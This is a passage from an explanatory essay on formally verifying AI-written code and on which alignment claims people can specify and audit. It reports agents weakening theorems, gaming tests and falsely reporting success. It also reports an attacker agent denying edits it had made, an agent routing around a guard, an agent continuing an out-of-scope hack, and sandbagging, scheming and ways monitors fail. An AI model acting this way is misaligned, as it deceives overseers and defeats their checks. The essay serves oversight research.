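The verified checker for basic certificates accepted this proof because the formula it received really was contradictory, but Sundance had in effect misformalised the user's problem. Philipp's checkers for z3's certificates guard against this by reading the original input directly and counting an answer as certified only if it depends on assumptions still in force. The programs that read the input therefore have to be right, but they are among the parts that nobody has proved correct.

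### What the agents' own tests missed

The agents' tests often passed when something was wrong. To check Verus's translation, the agents wrote a specification of AIR, one of Verus's internal languages. The specification failed four of six independent reviews before Philipp froze it, but the validator program, which relied on it, reported complete success every time.

In the fourth round, the reviewer got a false query through the whole system. Two trusted programs read the same text but placed the end of a specially constructed name at different points, so they were checking different things. The agents made both programs use the same rules, then compared them on two million fuzzed and altered inputs and found no other mismatch.

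The code that reads queries about machine numbers had no second version to compare it with. A review tried 18 deliberate changes to it, and the agents' tests missed 15 of them. Three of the missed changes could have led to false certifications, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 changes.

A checker could also reach the right decision and print the wrong one. In one altered version, the checker printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, yet Verus still accepted its code because the theorem covered only the decision, not the message. After the agents extended the proof to cover the choice of message, Verus rejected all 23 alterations of this kind. The few lines that print the message remain unproved.

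Philipp says he can't tell from his data whether the agents made honest mistakes or were gaming the checks. In at least one case, an agent reported its own error. Its test was supposed to compare files but had the wrong file names, so it compared nothing.

### Planting defects in the process

Philipp first asked AI agents to attack the system while deceiving the agent that approves changes, but the attackers' safety guardrails blocked or halted the work. One attacker had already altered the code that prints verdicts, but stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

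He switched to a fixed catalogue of 61 planted defects. None of the 44 aimed at the proof checkers or the translation validator got through, but 14 of the 17 aimed at the tools that enforce the process did, through five gaps. Three of the gaps were in existing protections. The guard on frozen specifications missed some ways of changing a file, and the scanner overlooked proof bypasses in two situations. The other two gaps were that nothing detected tests that could never fail and nothing kept the code that prints verdicts unchanged. The agent coordinating the work then searched for every place the translation validator was used and found a sixth gap, which was that nothing required the validator to run.

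The agents closed the gaps, and every planted defect now fails the checks. But the second round of tests used the same defects that had guided the repairs, so it can't show how well the repaired tools would stop a new attack.

The guards run under the same computer account as the agents they restrain, so an agent might disable them. During the tests, a guard blocked the coordinating agent from deleting some leftover work, which was a legitimate task. The agent then tried another command that the guard didn't cover, and a separate permission system stopped it. Philipp leaves moving the guards out of the agents' reach to future work. Anyone adopting a system like this should do that first, because an agent that disabled the guards could then change the frozen specifications they protect.

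### SymCrypt and the value of an outside standard

Microsoft uses Lean, an established proof checker, to verify code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used in Windows. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents wrote about 125,000 lines of Lean proof covering 16,680 lines of Rust. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, test builds of Windows already use the verified code for ML-KEM and for SHA-3, a method for computing digital fingerprints.

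In Ho and colleagues' project, as in Philipp's, agents writing proofs can't change a specification without human approval. Ho's team reports that models still try to "cheat" with unsound assumptions or weakened goals, and considers careful human review of the theorem statements essential.

Their reviewers have more to check the specifications against than Philipp's reviewer had for AIR. The specifications follow published standards, line by line where possible, so a cryptographer can read the two side by side. They are also executable, so people can run them on the official test cases. The core specifications come to 2,827 lines, about half as many as Philipp's reviewer had to review.

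The proofs exposed bugs. In FrodoKEM, another method for agreeing on encryption keys, a comparison routine shifted a number by 8 places instead of 16, so the program could return a value that depended on secret data after a security check failed.

The SymCrypt result has a large trusted base, which includes the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, and hand-written descriptions of some processor instructions. Some of the proofs use native evaluation, so the base also includes Lean's compiler. The proofs don't cover timing leaks, which Microsoft checks for with other tests.

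### When one model writes both the program and its model of the machine

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that translates programs into machine code as they run. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the engine and proved in Lean that, on a model of the processor and operating system, the finished executable never crashes. Ebner sent about 180 prompts over four weeks, 68 of which were variants of "Excellent work, please continue!" The work produced about 485,000 lines of Lean.

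Two bugs survived the proof.

- After writing new machine code, the engine has to ask the operating system to clear old instructions from the processor's cache. It ignored the possibility that this request might fail. The model of the machine left out the cache.
- The engine stores memory addresses in 48 bits. The model assumed that addresses would always be low enough to fit, but on some systems they can be higher.

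In both cases, an agent had built the same optimistic assumption into both the engine and the model of the machine. Ebner then asked an agent based on a different AI model how strong the safety claim was, and it identified both assumptions within minutes. After the agents corrected the model of the machine, the proofs failed at the faulty code.

This is one case, and a fresh copy of the original AI model might have found the problems too. But the review took little effort, and Philipp's project had nothing like it because all his agents used models from the same family. He accepts that running agents in separate sessions doesn't make their errors independent. His two checkers use different kernels and solvers, which gives some protection against shared mistakes in proofs but none against shared mistakes in specifications and reviews. He suggests using a second model family for one member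 of each pair.

Not every specification that agents write needs outside review. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes 1.6 million lines of Rocq about xv6, a small operating system. If agents write conflicting specifications for two xv6 functions, the proof of the overall theorem fails, so people can concentrate on reviewing that theorem and the model of the machine.

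A proof can also fail because the statement is wrong. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that agents translated CompCert's proofs into Lean, completing 4,908 proof obligations. One statement had lost two assumptions in translation. The agents proved it false with a counterexample, which Lean's kernel checked, and repaired the statement under a review procedure. This is much better than assuming the missing facts, but it depends on somebody controlling when an agent may change a statement.

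*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) reports that agents gave up on difficult theorems in several ways. Some weakened the conclusion, some added assumptions, and some left part of the proof unfinished and gave a reason why that was acceptable. Rinard only scanned the definitions of the source language and the processor, and concluded that they looked "broadly plausibly correct". The processor definition has a known error. It rounds twice for an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, while the real processor rounds once.

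Philipp's single-author paper describes one run of the process. It shows that agents can produce convincing evidence for faulty work, but not how often they do. The certificates don't have this problem, because anyone with the files can recheck them.

### Behaviour the specification never mentions

The frozen specification for Philipp's basic certificate checker requires only that it never accept a bad proof. A checker that rejects every proof satisfies it. So does one that works normally but rejects valid proofs when it receives a secret signal, or one that copies its input somewhere else. Philipp didn't build either of the last two, but he points out that every automatic check in his system would let them through.

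His tests show the same weakness on a small scale. When he made 492 small changes to verified code, verification caught 396. Of the 96 it missed, 32 only made a program reject more than it should.

When a checker wrongly rejects a solver certificate, this usually only causes a delay, because the user can investigate or try another solver. Wrong rejections matter more if people treat rejection as evidence that something is wrong. They then need a completeness theorem, a proof that the checker accepts everything it should.

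Rinard proved that Axon, a compiler written by Claude, produces a result for every well-formed program. He added this totality theorem because his other theorems, which guarantee that any program Axon produces behaves like the original, would also hold for a compiler that never produced anything. If Axon's certificate checker rejects an optimisation, the compiler leaves it out and still produces a result.

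A totality theorem doesn't stop a program from copying its input elsewhere. To prevent that, someone would have to write a separate requirement about where data may go, or run the checker in a sandbox with no network access and no permission to write files.

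## Turning an alignment claim into something a verifier can check

A rule about where a program may send data is one of the easier things to ask of an AI system. Overseers want much more than that, and some of it is hard even to state. Compare two claims about an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through software tools such as file readers and web browsers:

- This agent's actions never send data outside a set boundary.
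- This agent does not deceive its overseers.

A company would want to know both before giving an agent access to its customer records. Currently, a proof checker can only help with the claim about data.

### Where the data may go

Suppose the software around the agent records every action as an entry with fixed fields. A "read" entry has a file path, and a "send" entry has a destination and contents. Somebody also writes a list of approved destinations. The specification is then that, in every record the agent could produce, every "send" entry has a destination on the approved list.

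A few lines of code can test one record against this. Proving that every possible record passes takes much more work, but the goal of the proof is clear.

People can still get the specification wrong. Fetching a web page sends the page's address to a server, and an agent can put a customer's name in that address, so "fetch" has to count as sending. An approved recipient may forward what it receives. If the software never writes "send" entries, every record passes. But these are ordinary specification mistakes, and test records, such as one with a name in a web address, can expose them.

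### Four attempts at "does not deceive"

One candidate specification is that everything the agent tells its overseers is true. An agent that repeats a wrong figure from a file violates this without deceiving anyone. An agent that deletes 50 failing tests and then reports "I ran 200 tests and 198 passed" satisfies it, even though the report misleads its overseers.

The claim *the agent never says anything it believes to be false* allows for honest mistakes, but no field in the record shows what the agent believes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses the same difficulty with a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying that rule requires a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody can interpret its internal workings. The agent that deleted the tests also passes again, because it believes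 what it said.

If the specification is *nothing the agent says or leaves out gives an overseer a false belief*, the deleted tests now count as deception. But this specification depends on what the overseer believes, so an honest agent violates it whenever a tired overseer misreads a clear report. Adding "on purpose" would excuse the honest agent, but then somebody has to define the agent's intentions.

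*Whenever the agent reports an action, the record contains that action.* A program can check this if the reports have a fixed form. The check would catch an agent that claims to have run tests it never ran, but it wouldn't catch the deleted tests. If a further rule required the report to include every deletion, the agent could mention the deletions on page 90. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies like this may match people's judgement in normal situations and stop matching it once a system optimises for them.

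These attempts all fail at the specification, before anything has to be proved. Each specification either contains a word that nobody can define in terms of anything observable, or defines all its words but permits some kinds of deception.

### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to show that those systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They think testing cannot provide strong enough evidence. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Their alternative to relying on testing, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts.

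- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world outside it, including what the modellers are unsure of. For the data claim, it would describe the network and the ways data can leave.
- The *safety specification* states, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right. The guarantee may be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

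A guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and somebody has proved a plan safe for n steps. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.0001, that is about 0.90 for 1,000 steps but only 0.37 for 10,000, so a long-running agent needs a very accurate model.

People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. This works well for the data claim, because no data should leave whatever a person types, but badly for deception. If the model includes every belief an overseer could form after a message, even the most honest agent might leave the overseer misled, so no agent passes. If the model excludes some beliefs, somebody has to justify the exclusions. A commenter on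 *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2025 defence of the approach by Nora Ammann, asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that "never lies" raises similar problems, but they reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. That is only partly right. A developer can train a model on examples of lies that people recognise without defining "lie", but a proof that the model never lies requires a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates differ.

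Meanwhile, they recommend starting with tasks that need no such definition. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted locations.

### Scalable Formal Oversight

Von Hippel makes a narrower case in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (SFO, 2026). He argues that aligning AI systems may be impossible, but people will still want to use very capable ones, so they need ways to audit their work. Formal methods provide a way to do this, at least for code, and they don't depend on the model that wrote it: "SFO is about the box, not the monster you put in it." If people can express a safety requirement formally, the audit is as reliable as the formal method, however strange the model is.

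He lists flaws in his own argument. Code can meet every stated requirement and still be dangerous in a way that nobody specified or could specify, such as by containing psychologically harmful text. A very capable system might hack the verifier. Many tasks also have nothing to do with code.

Some of his research problems are directly relevant to the data claim. An agent may be able to combine harmless-looking tools, such as one that fetches web pages and one that displays files, to do something its owners never meant to allow. Von Hippel wants a theory that shows when a set of permissions crosses a threshold, such as letting an agent communicate covertly with other agents.

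Von Hippel's largest concession is about specification, which he calls "exceedingly difficult, even for experts". He writes that nobody has come close to making it easier, and that most of his other problems probably depend on it in practice. A reader replied that better tools would only move the difficulty, since no proof can show that a specification is adequate. Von Hippel agreed with the whole comment. His agreement matters because it means that even if proofs become easy to produce, as he expects, the deception claim would be no easier to specify.

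### What became of ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first, with £59 million. Its aim in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that lets people verify the AI's safety.

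The programme has since scaled back its ambitions for controlling AI and expanded its work on verifying software. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. ARIA cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Its last listed call, which closed on 1 July 2026, sought teams to verify security-critical components and teams to attack them. Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser, and it is due to end in late 2027.

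ARIA is therefore concentrating on claims like the one about data. Ammann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. Part of the programme studies how to help people do this, and how to make specifications reflect the preferences of those they affect.

### Dickson's objections

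Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs won't give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Like Fetzer, he objects that proofs can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. Engineers verified that bugs would not make the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software fail, but that didn't guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for around a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave most of the risk.

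He says modelling the rest is far beyond current science. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data that nobody has, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. He doubts that AI will solve these problems before the dangerous systems arrive.

His last objection is that somebody has to confirm that the machine in front of them is the one the proof is about. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't do this.

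A reply published with the post calls parts of it a straw man. Dickson argues against proving DNA harmless by simulating whole human bodies, but Dalrymple and colleagues also proposed a much narrower project, a synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. Martinez Suñe objects that the approach doesn't require a zero failure rate, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Supporters also point out that engineers can design new machines to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify existing ones.

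The replies are persuasive for narrow claims. For example, whether a program sent data to an unapproved address doesn't depend on what happens in anyone's cells, although Dickson's question about which machine is running still applies. Allowing a small probability of harm helps less than it seems to, because people still need a model to calculate that probability.

His example of misinformation is harder to answer. A genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where an answer will end up or whose mind to model. None of these replies includes a specification that handles this problem. Ammann ranks Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* with Dickson's post among the most substantive critiques. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but says it is no substitute for working on AI safety.

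### A proof about the software around the agent

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves something close to the data claim for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. A framework is ordinary software that carries out a model's outputs as actions, so people can verify it without verifying the model.

1. Moon and Varshney define a type called Action, which lists everything the agent can ask the framework to do.
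2. In the verification language Dafny, they represent the AI as a procedure with no contents. Dafny therefore has to allow for it returning any action at any time.
3. They state a policy. The agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps.
4. They prove that every step of a detailed model of the framework corresponds to a step of a simpler model that obeys the policy. By induction, every event obeys it, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses. When the framework refuses an action, the step simply has no effect.

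The proof doesn't depend on the AI's training or motives, so it would still hold for a more capable or hostile model. This is valuable because an agent can recognise a limit and ignore it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluator METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, that its task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded that it should continue.

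The guarantee holds only if every outside effect passes through the verified interface, so it does not cover Python code that reaches the network directly. The formal model also leaves out concurrency, timing, operating-system bugs and hardware faults. Users must also trust the policy, Dafny, its compiler, and the small piece of code that turns the language model's output into an Action. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox as well. They warn that if one of the permitted actions is "run any command", the guarantee covers little more than that the agent ran commands.

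PocketFlow's policy also doesn't prove the data claim, because it restricts which tools the agent calls but not what data passes through them. If an approved tool fetches web pages, the agent can send data out in the URLs it requests. Proving the data claim would require an Action type with a field for the destination and a policy that restricts the destination.

Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness and deception. This matters for data too, because somebody controls the list of approved destinations, and an agent that persuades its overseer to approve another address can send data there without violating the specification. Von Hippel, discussing how to confine a very capable system, warns that if you don't know what it is using to get out, "you are probably the actuator". Whoever edits the list should therefore not rely on the agent's account of why it needs changing.

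### The safety condition that applied to nothing

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow. To stop the models from copying the code into the specification, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the step that chose the safety property. They then ran the process on two agents with and without this restriction.

One agent looked up documents before answering, and the standard template for safety properties had no fields for this behavior. With the barrier, the language model used an existing field as a stand-in, so the safety condition applied to something. Without the barrier, the model identified the mismatch and left the field empty. Because the condition covered only that field's contents, this made it vacuous.

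Dafny accepted the proof, which also passed the process's three quality gates because they examined a different part of it. One gate was a vacuity check like the one for the server that received no requests. Anyone who deployed the agent based on these results would have had no check on the effects in question. Moon and Varshney propose also testing that whatever a safety condition refers to is non-empty in at least one state the system can reach.

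The barrier prevented this failure in their experiment, but four runs are too few to show how often it would.

### Why no general procedure exists

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that nobody can build a procedure that certifies the safety of every sufficiently general AI system. Much of the argument rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

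For example, no checker can decide, for every program, whether it will ever send data outside the boundary. Given any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P in a closed simulation and sends a file outside only if P finishes. A checker that could decide whether Q ever sends data outside could therefore decide whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P.

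If Q has to send everything through a gate that refuses unapproved destinations, it obeys the rule whether or not P finishes. The proof relies only on the gate, so nobody has to answer the impossible question about P. Moon and Varshney's proof works the same way, with the AI in place of P.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that the problem remains even though real computers are finite, because by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot's, no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite configurations. For one fixed finite system, an exhaustive search can settle the question in principle, though it may take impossibly long.

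He also considers systems that modify themselves. If a modification rule can turn some safe system into an unsafe one, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next change will preserve safety. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A company could retrain the model inside a verified framework every day, and the proof would still hold as long as the framework stayed the same. Gumbau Mezquita says this kind of containment sacrifices generality, which is fair, but many owners of an agent would gladly accept that.

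Großmann, who is generally pessimistic about alignment, surveys related results and notes that they concern the worst case. They don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. His example of a target that people can state explicitly is limiting an agent to approved actions.

The deception claim is stuck because nobody has defined the set of behaviours that would count as acceptable. Gumbau Mezquita's proofs start from a property already defined as such a set, so the theorems have little to do with the problem.

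### Which claims people can specify

There is plenty of demand for verifying claims about data. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society. Formal verification of security properties, such as that data cannot be removed without authorisation, came ninth in importance on its list. The table sorts the claim about data removal and other common claims by whether people can write a specification for them now.

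| Claim about the agent | Specifiable now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends data only to approved destinations | Yes | The software can record every destination |
| Uses only approved tools, for a limited number of steps | Yes | A program can check both from the record |
| Makes no payment without a person's approval | Yes | Payments and approvals are both recordable events |
| Stops when told to | In part | "Halts within a second of the signal" is precise, but "doesn't talk people out of sending the signal" is not |
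| Reports its own actions accurately | In part | A program can compare a report with the record, but can't tell which omissions mislead |
| Writes secure code | In part | People can specify known kinds of vulnerability, but not ones nobody has thought of |
| Won't help to make a dangerous pathogen | In part | A list can cover known sequences, but nobody can yet define danger for new ones |
| Behaves the same when unobserved | In part | A rule can require the same behaviour with and without a known cue, but nobody can list every cue |
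| Doesn't deceive or manipulate its overseers | No | It depends on beliefs and intentions that nobody can define over a record |
| Gives no harmful advice | No | "Harm" is vague, and the result depends on what people do with the advice |
| Acts in line with human values | No | People disagree about values, and contact with AI may itself change them |

The "in part" claims are the easiest to oversell. A company that has proved its agent halts within a second of a signal may advertise "verified shutdown", and a customer may take this to mean that the agent won't resist being shut down. The customer should ask for the specification and a list of what the company wanted to include in it but couldn't. The "no" claims have no specification, so developers use benchmarks and safety assessments instead.

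A claim can move up the table when someone finds a way to record what it refers to. "No payment without approval" can be specified only because software can log approvals. If researchers learned to read a model's beliefs reliably, "never says anything it believes to be false" could move up too, but the agent that deleted 50 tests would still pass that check.

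## Relying on alignment checks whose specification no human can audit

When nobody can precisely specify a property, such as an agent not deceiving its overseers, developers usually test for it with a set of scenarios and a language model that judges the results. The scenarios and the judge then serve as the specification, since whatever the judge accepts counts as good behaviour. People can read the scenarios and the judge's instructions, but nobody has written down exactly what the judge will accept.

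Anthropic ran a check of this kind on its model Claude Opus 4.6, looking for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. According to passages quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded transcripts and a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged. Such a review corrects Sonnet 4.5's false alarms but not its misses, and Anthropic acknowledged that subtle enough sandbagging "could easily go undetected".

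### Evaluating the work or whatever produced it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for instance, a reader can check its equations or ask who wrote it and how. Most real evaluations do some of both.

A proof checker evaluates only the output. A judging model is far less dependable, so people who use one also need evidence about the process that produced the output. They may know from experience that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer. For an AI system, Carlsmith suggests studying its behaviour in many settings and examining its internal workings to predict whether a system that does good work where people can check it also does so where they can't. Scheming, in which a system strategically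 pursues a hidden aim, weakens this evidence because the system can behave well whenever it recognises a test.

Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a number to improve, such as a benchmark score. Most experimental science doesn't, but experts have a good record of judging it because later experiments expose many mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can only think and argue, and they often fail to reach agreement. He is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that resembles experimental science, but worries most about conceptual alignment research, which includes deciding whether a whole body of evidence shows that a system is safe.

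### False assurance without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, is mainly about that decision. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to assess the next. This research produces an estimate of how likely the next generation is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

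Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, even if no agent sabotages the work.

1. Some of the research is hard to supervise, because it has no clear standard of success and people misjudge it systematically. Deciding what a good score on an honesty benchmark implies about a much more capable system is an example.
2. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve. Reviewers penalise the errors they notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they miss.
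3. Even if every individual result is correct, people can combine the results wrongly by treating them as independent when they share an assumption.
4. In other fields, later experience corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. With alignment, the correcting experience could be the deployment of a dangerous system.

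They add that agents may make mistakes unlike any a human would make, produce more research than people have time to review, and eventually use arguments nobody can follow.

The third step is easy to underestimate. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. If a scheming agent would pass each paper's test half the time, and the tests were independent, it would pass all ten about once in 1,000 times. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how agents behave. If there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong, and a scheming agent would pass every test if it were, the agent's chance of passing all ten is about 10%, roughly 100 times higher. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely lower that chance.

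The argument is good, but parts of it are untested. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Evaluators caught those cases, so the figures show that models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers miss it. The finding that programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions is better evidence for that. Nobody has measured whether AI-written alignment research contains more hidden errors than human research, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that it could.

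### Ten failures that people could measure

Automated research has done well where people could agree on a measurement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults included agreeing with users who are wrong, lying under pressure and inventing facts.

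For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They described each proposed training method in writing before seeing any results. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The faulty model was then trained with the method for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the method on three to five benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, so a method got zero if performance on any single benchmark did not improve.

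For each fault, Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. They held in nearly all comparisons using Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

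The hidden benchmarks had to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. For example, Chen and colleagues say that a cure for a model that lies under pressure may not work on one that lies because somebody told it to. Their results therefore show that the agents did more than fit the visible tests, but they don't show that the agents cured every kind of deception.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored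 well by luck.

Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. In others, agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer, and a few runs involved more than one of these. None of the reported methods came from an excluded run. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught, and the model that confirmed each case was again Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

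One experiment came closer to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri produced both the score that Sonnet 5 optimised and the final result, so it was no longer an independent test here.

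### What the benchmarks leave open

People settled the specification before Chen and colleagues' agents started work. For each benchmark, a person inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses, checking that the answers were right and that the test really provoked the behaviour. This audit was small, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for the claim that a future system isn't scheming. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and that their agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. The two papers are therefore compatible.

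Many alignment claims are also hard to check because they assert that something is absent. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a trait during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. They accept behavioural tests as evidence that a capability is present or that bias stays within a limit, but not as evidence that a model has no hidden objective. This standard is too strict for models that hide their objectives imperfectly. If a test exposes half of those models, passing it is some evidence that a model has no hidden objective. The strength of that evidence depends on the test's detection rate, which someone has to measure.

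### A procedure for deciding

Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a check can work down this table. Narrowing or splitting the claim may produce a claim people can audit, and the ordinary checks on a specification then apply. If people still can't audit part of it, the later steps help estimate how often the check misses a problem and limit the damage when it does.

| Step | What it costs | Earlier failure it would have caught or contained |
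|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim until someone can audit it | The narrower claim may be too weak for the decision | lean-zip's archive reader crashed on a tiny file. A precise claim would have shown that no theorem covered the reader |
| Split the claim into auditable parts and check how they combine | Somebody has to work out what each part assumes about the others | In WPA2, the encryption was safe only if no counter value repeated, and the proof about the handshake didn't guarantee that |
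| Have separate systems search for counterexamples | People spend time on false leads | One AI model put the same mistakes into a JavaScript engine and its model of the machine. A different AI model found them within minutes |
| Test the verifier on planted faults | Skilled labour, and new faults after each repair | IronFleet's build tool reported success after its prover had crashed |
| Limit what depends on the verdict and keep the decision reversible | Slower work and less benefit from the system | Verdi erased its old saved data before the new copy was safe |
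| Decline to rely on the verdict | Whatever the system would have been useful for | A safety condition that applied to an empty field passed three automatic gates |

### Narrowing and splitting

The narrowest claims are formal statements that a proof checker can verify. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, thinks most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be formalised. But the failed attempts to specify "does not deceive" suggest that this is a long way off.

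A practical test is to have people who didn't write the narrowed claim use it to sort a few new cases. If they sort the cases differently, the claim still contains a word that needs defining.

Anyone who narrows a claim also has to keep readers from assuming the broader one. Chen and colleagues, for example, rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. The models' scores for following instructions still fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but the methods passed because those drops were within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues explain that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged. A reader who saw only "passed" might assume that the models had lost no ability.

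Splitting a claim helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research, since the parts may also need expert judgement. Carlsmith doubts that a large team without the relevant training could evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the task is divided.

The parts also have to add up to the original claim. If each part is a definite statement, someone can list its assumptions and check that another part establishes each one. If the parts are uncertain pieces of evidence, someone can list the assumptions they share and recalculate the overall support for the claim with each assumption false. In the example of the ten papers, this would show that the theory behind them needed a separate check.

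### Searching for counterexamples

People who can't audit a whole specification can often recognise a single bad case. A system that searches for bad cases therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy, as long as a person can examine what it finds.

It helps to search in more than one way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator look for them. For models that defer to users who are wrong, the investigator identified the behaviour in 17 of 64 runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 41 when it could also read Petri's transcripts. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, the transcripts reduced its successes from 60 to 37, because it relied on them too much and explored less. Running both kinds of search separately would have worked better than choosing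 one.

Even different kinds of AI judge may share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors between specialised judging models and general language models. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* points out that most of the evaluators in Anthropic's assessment of that model came from the same model family. Its author concludes that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

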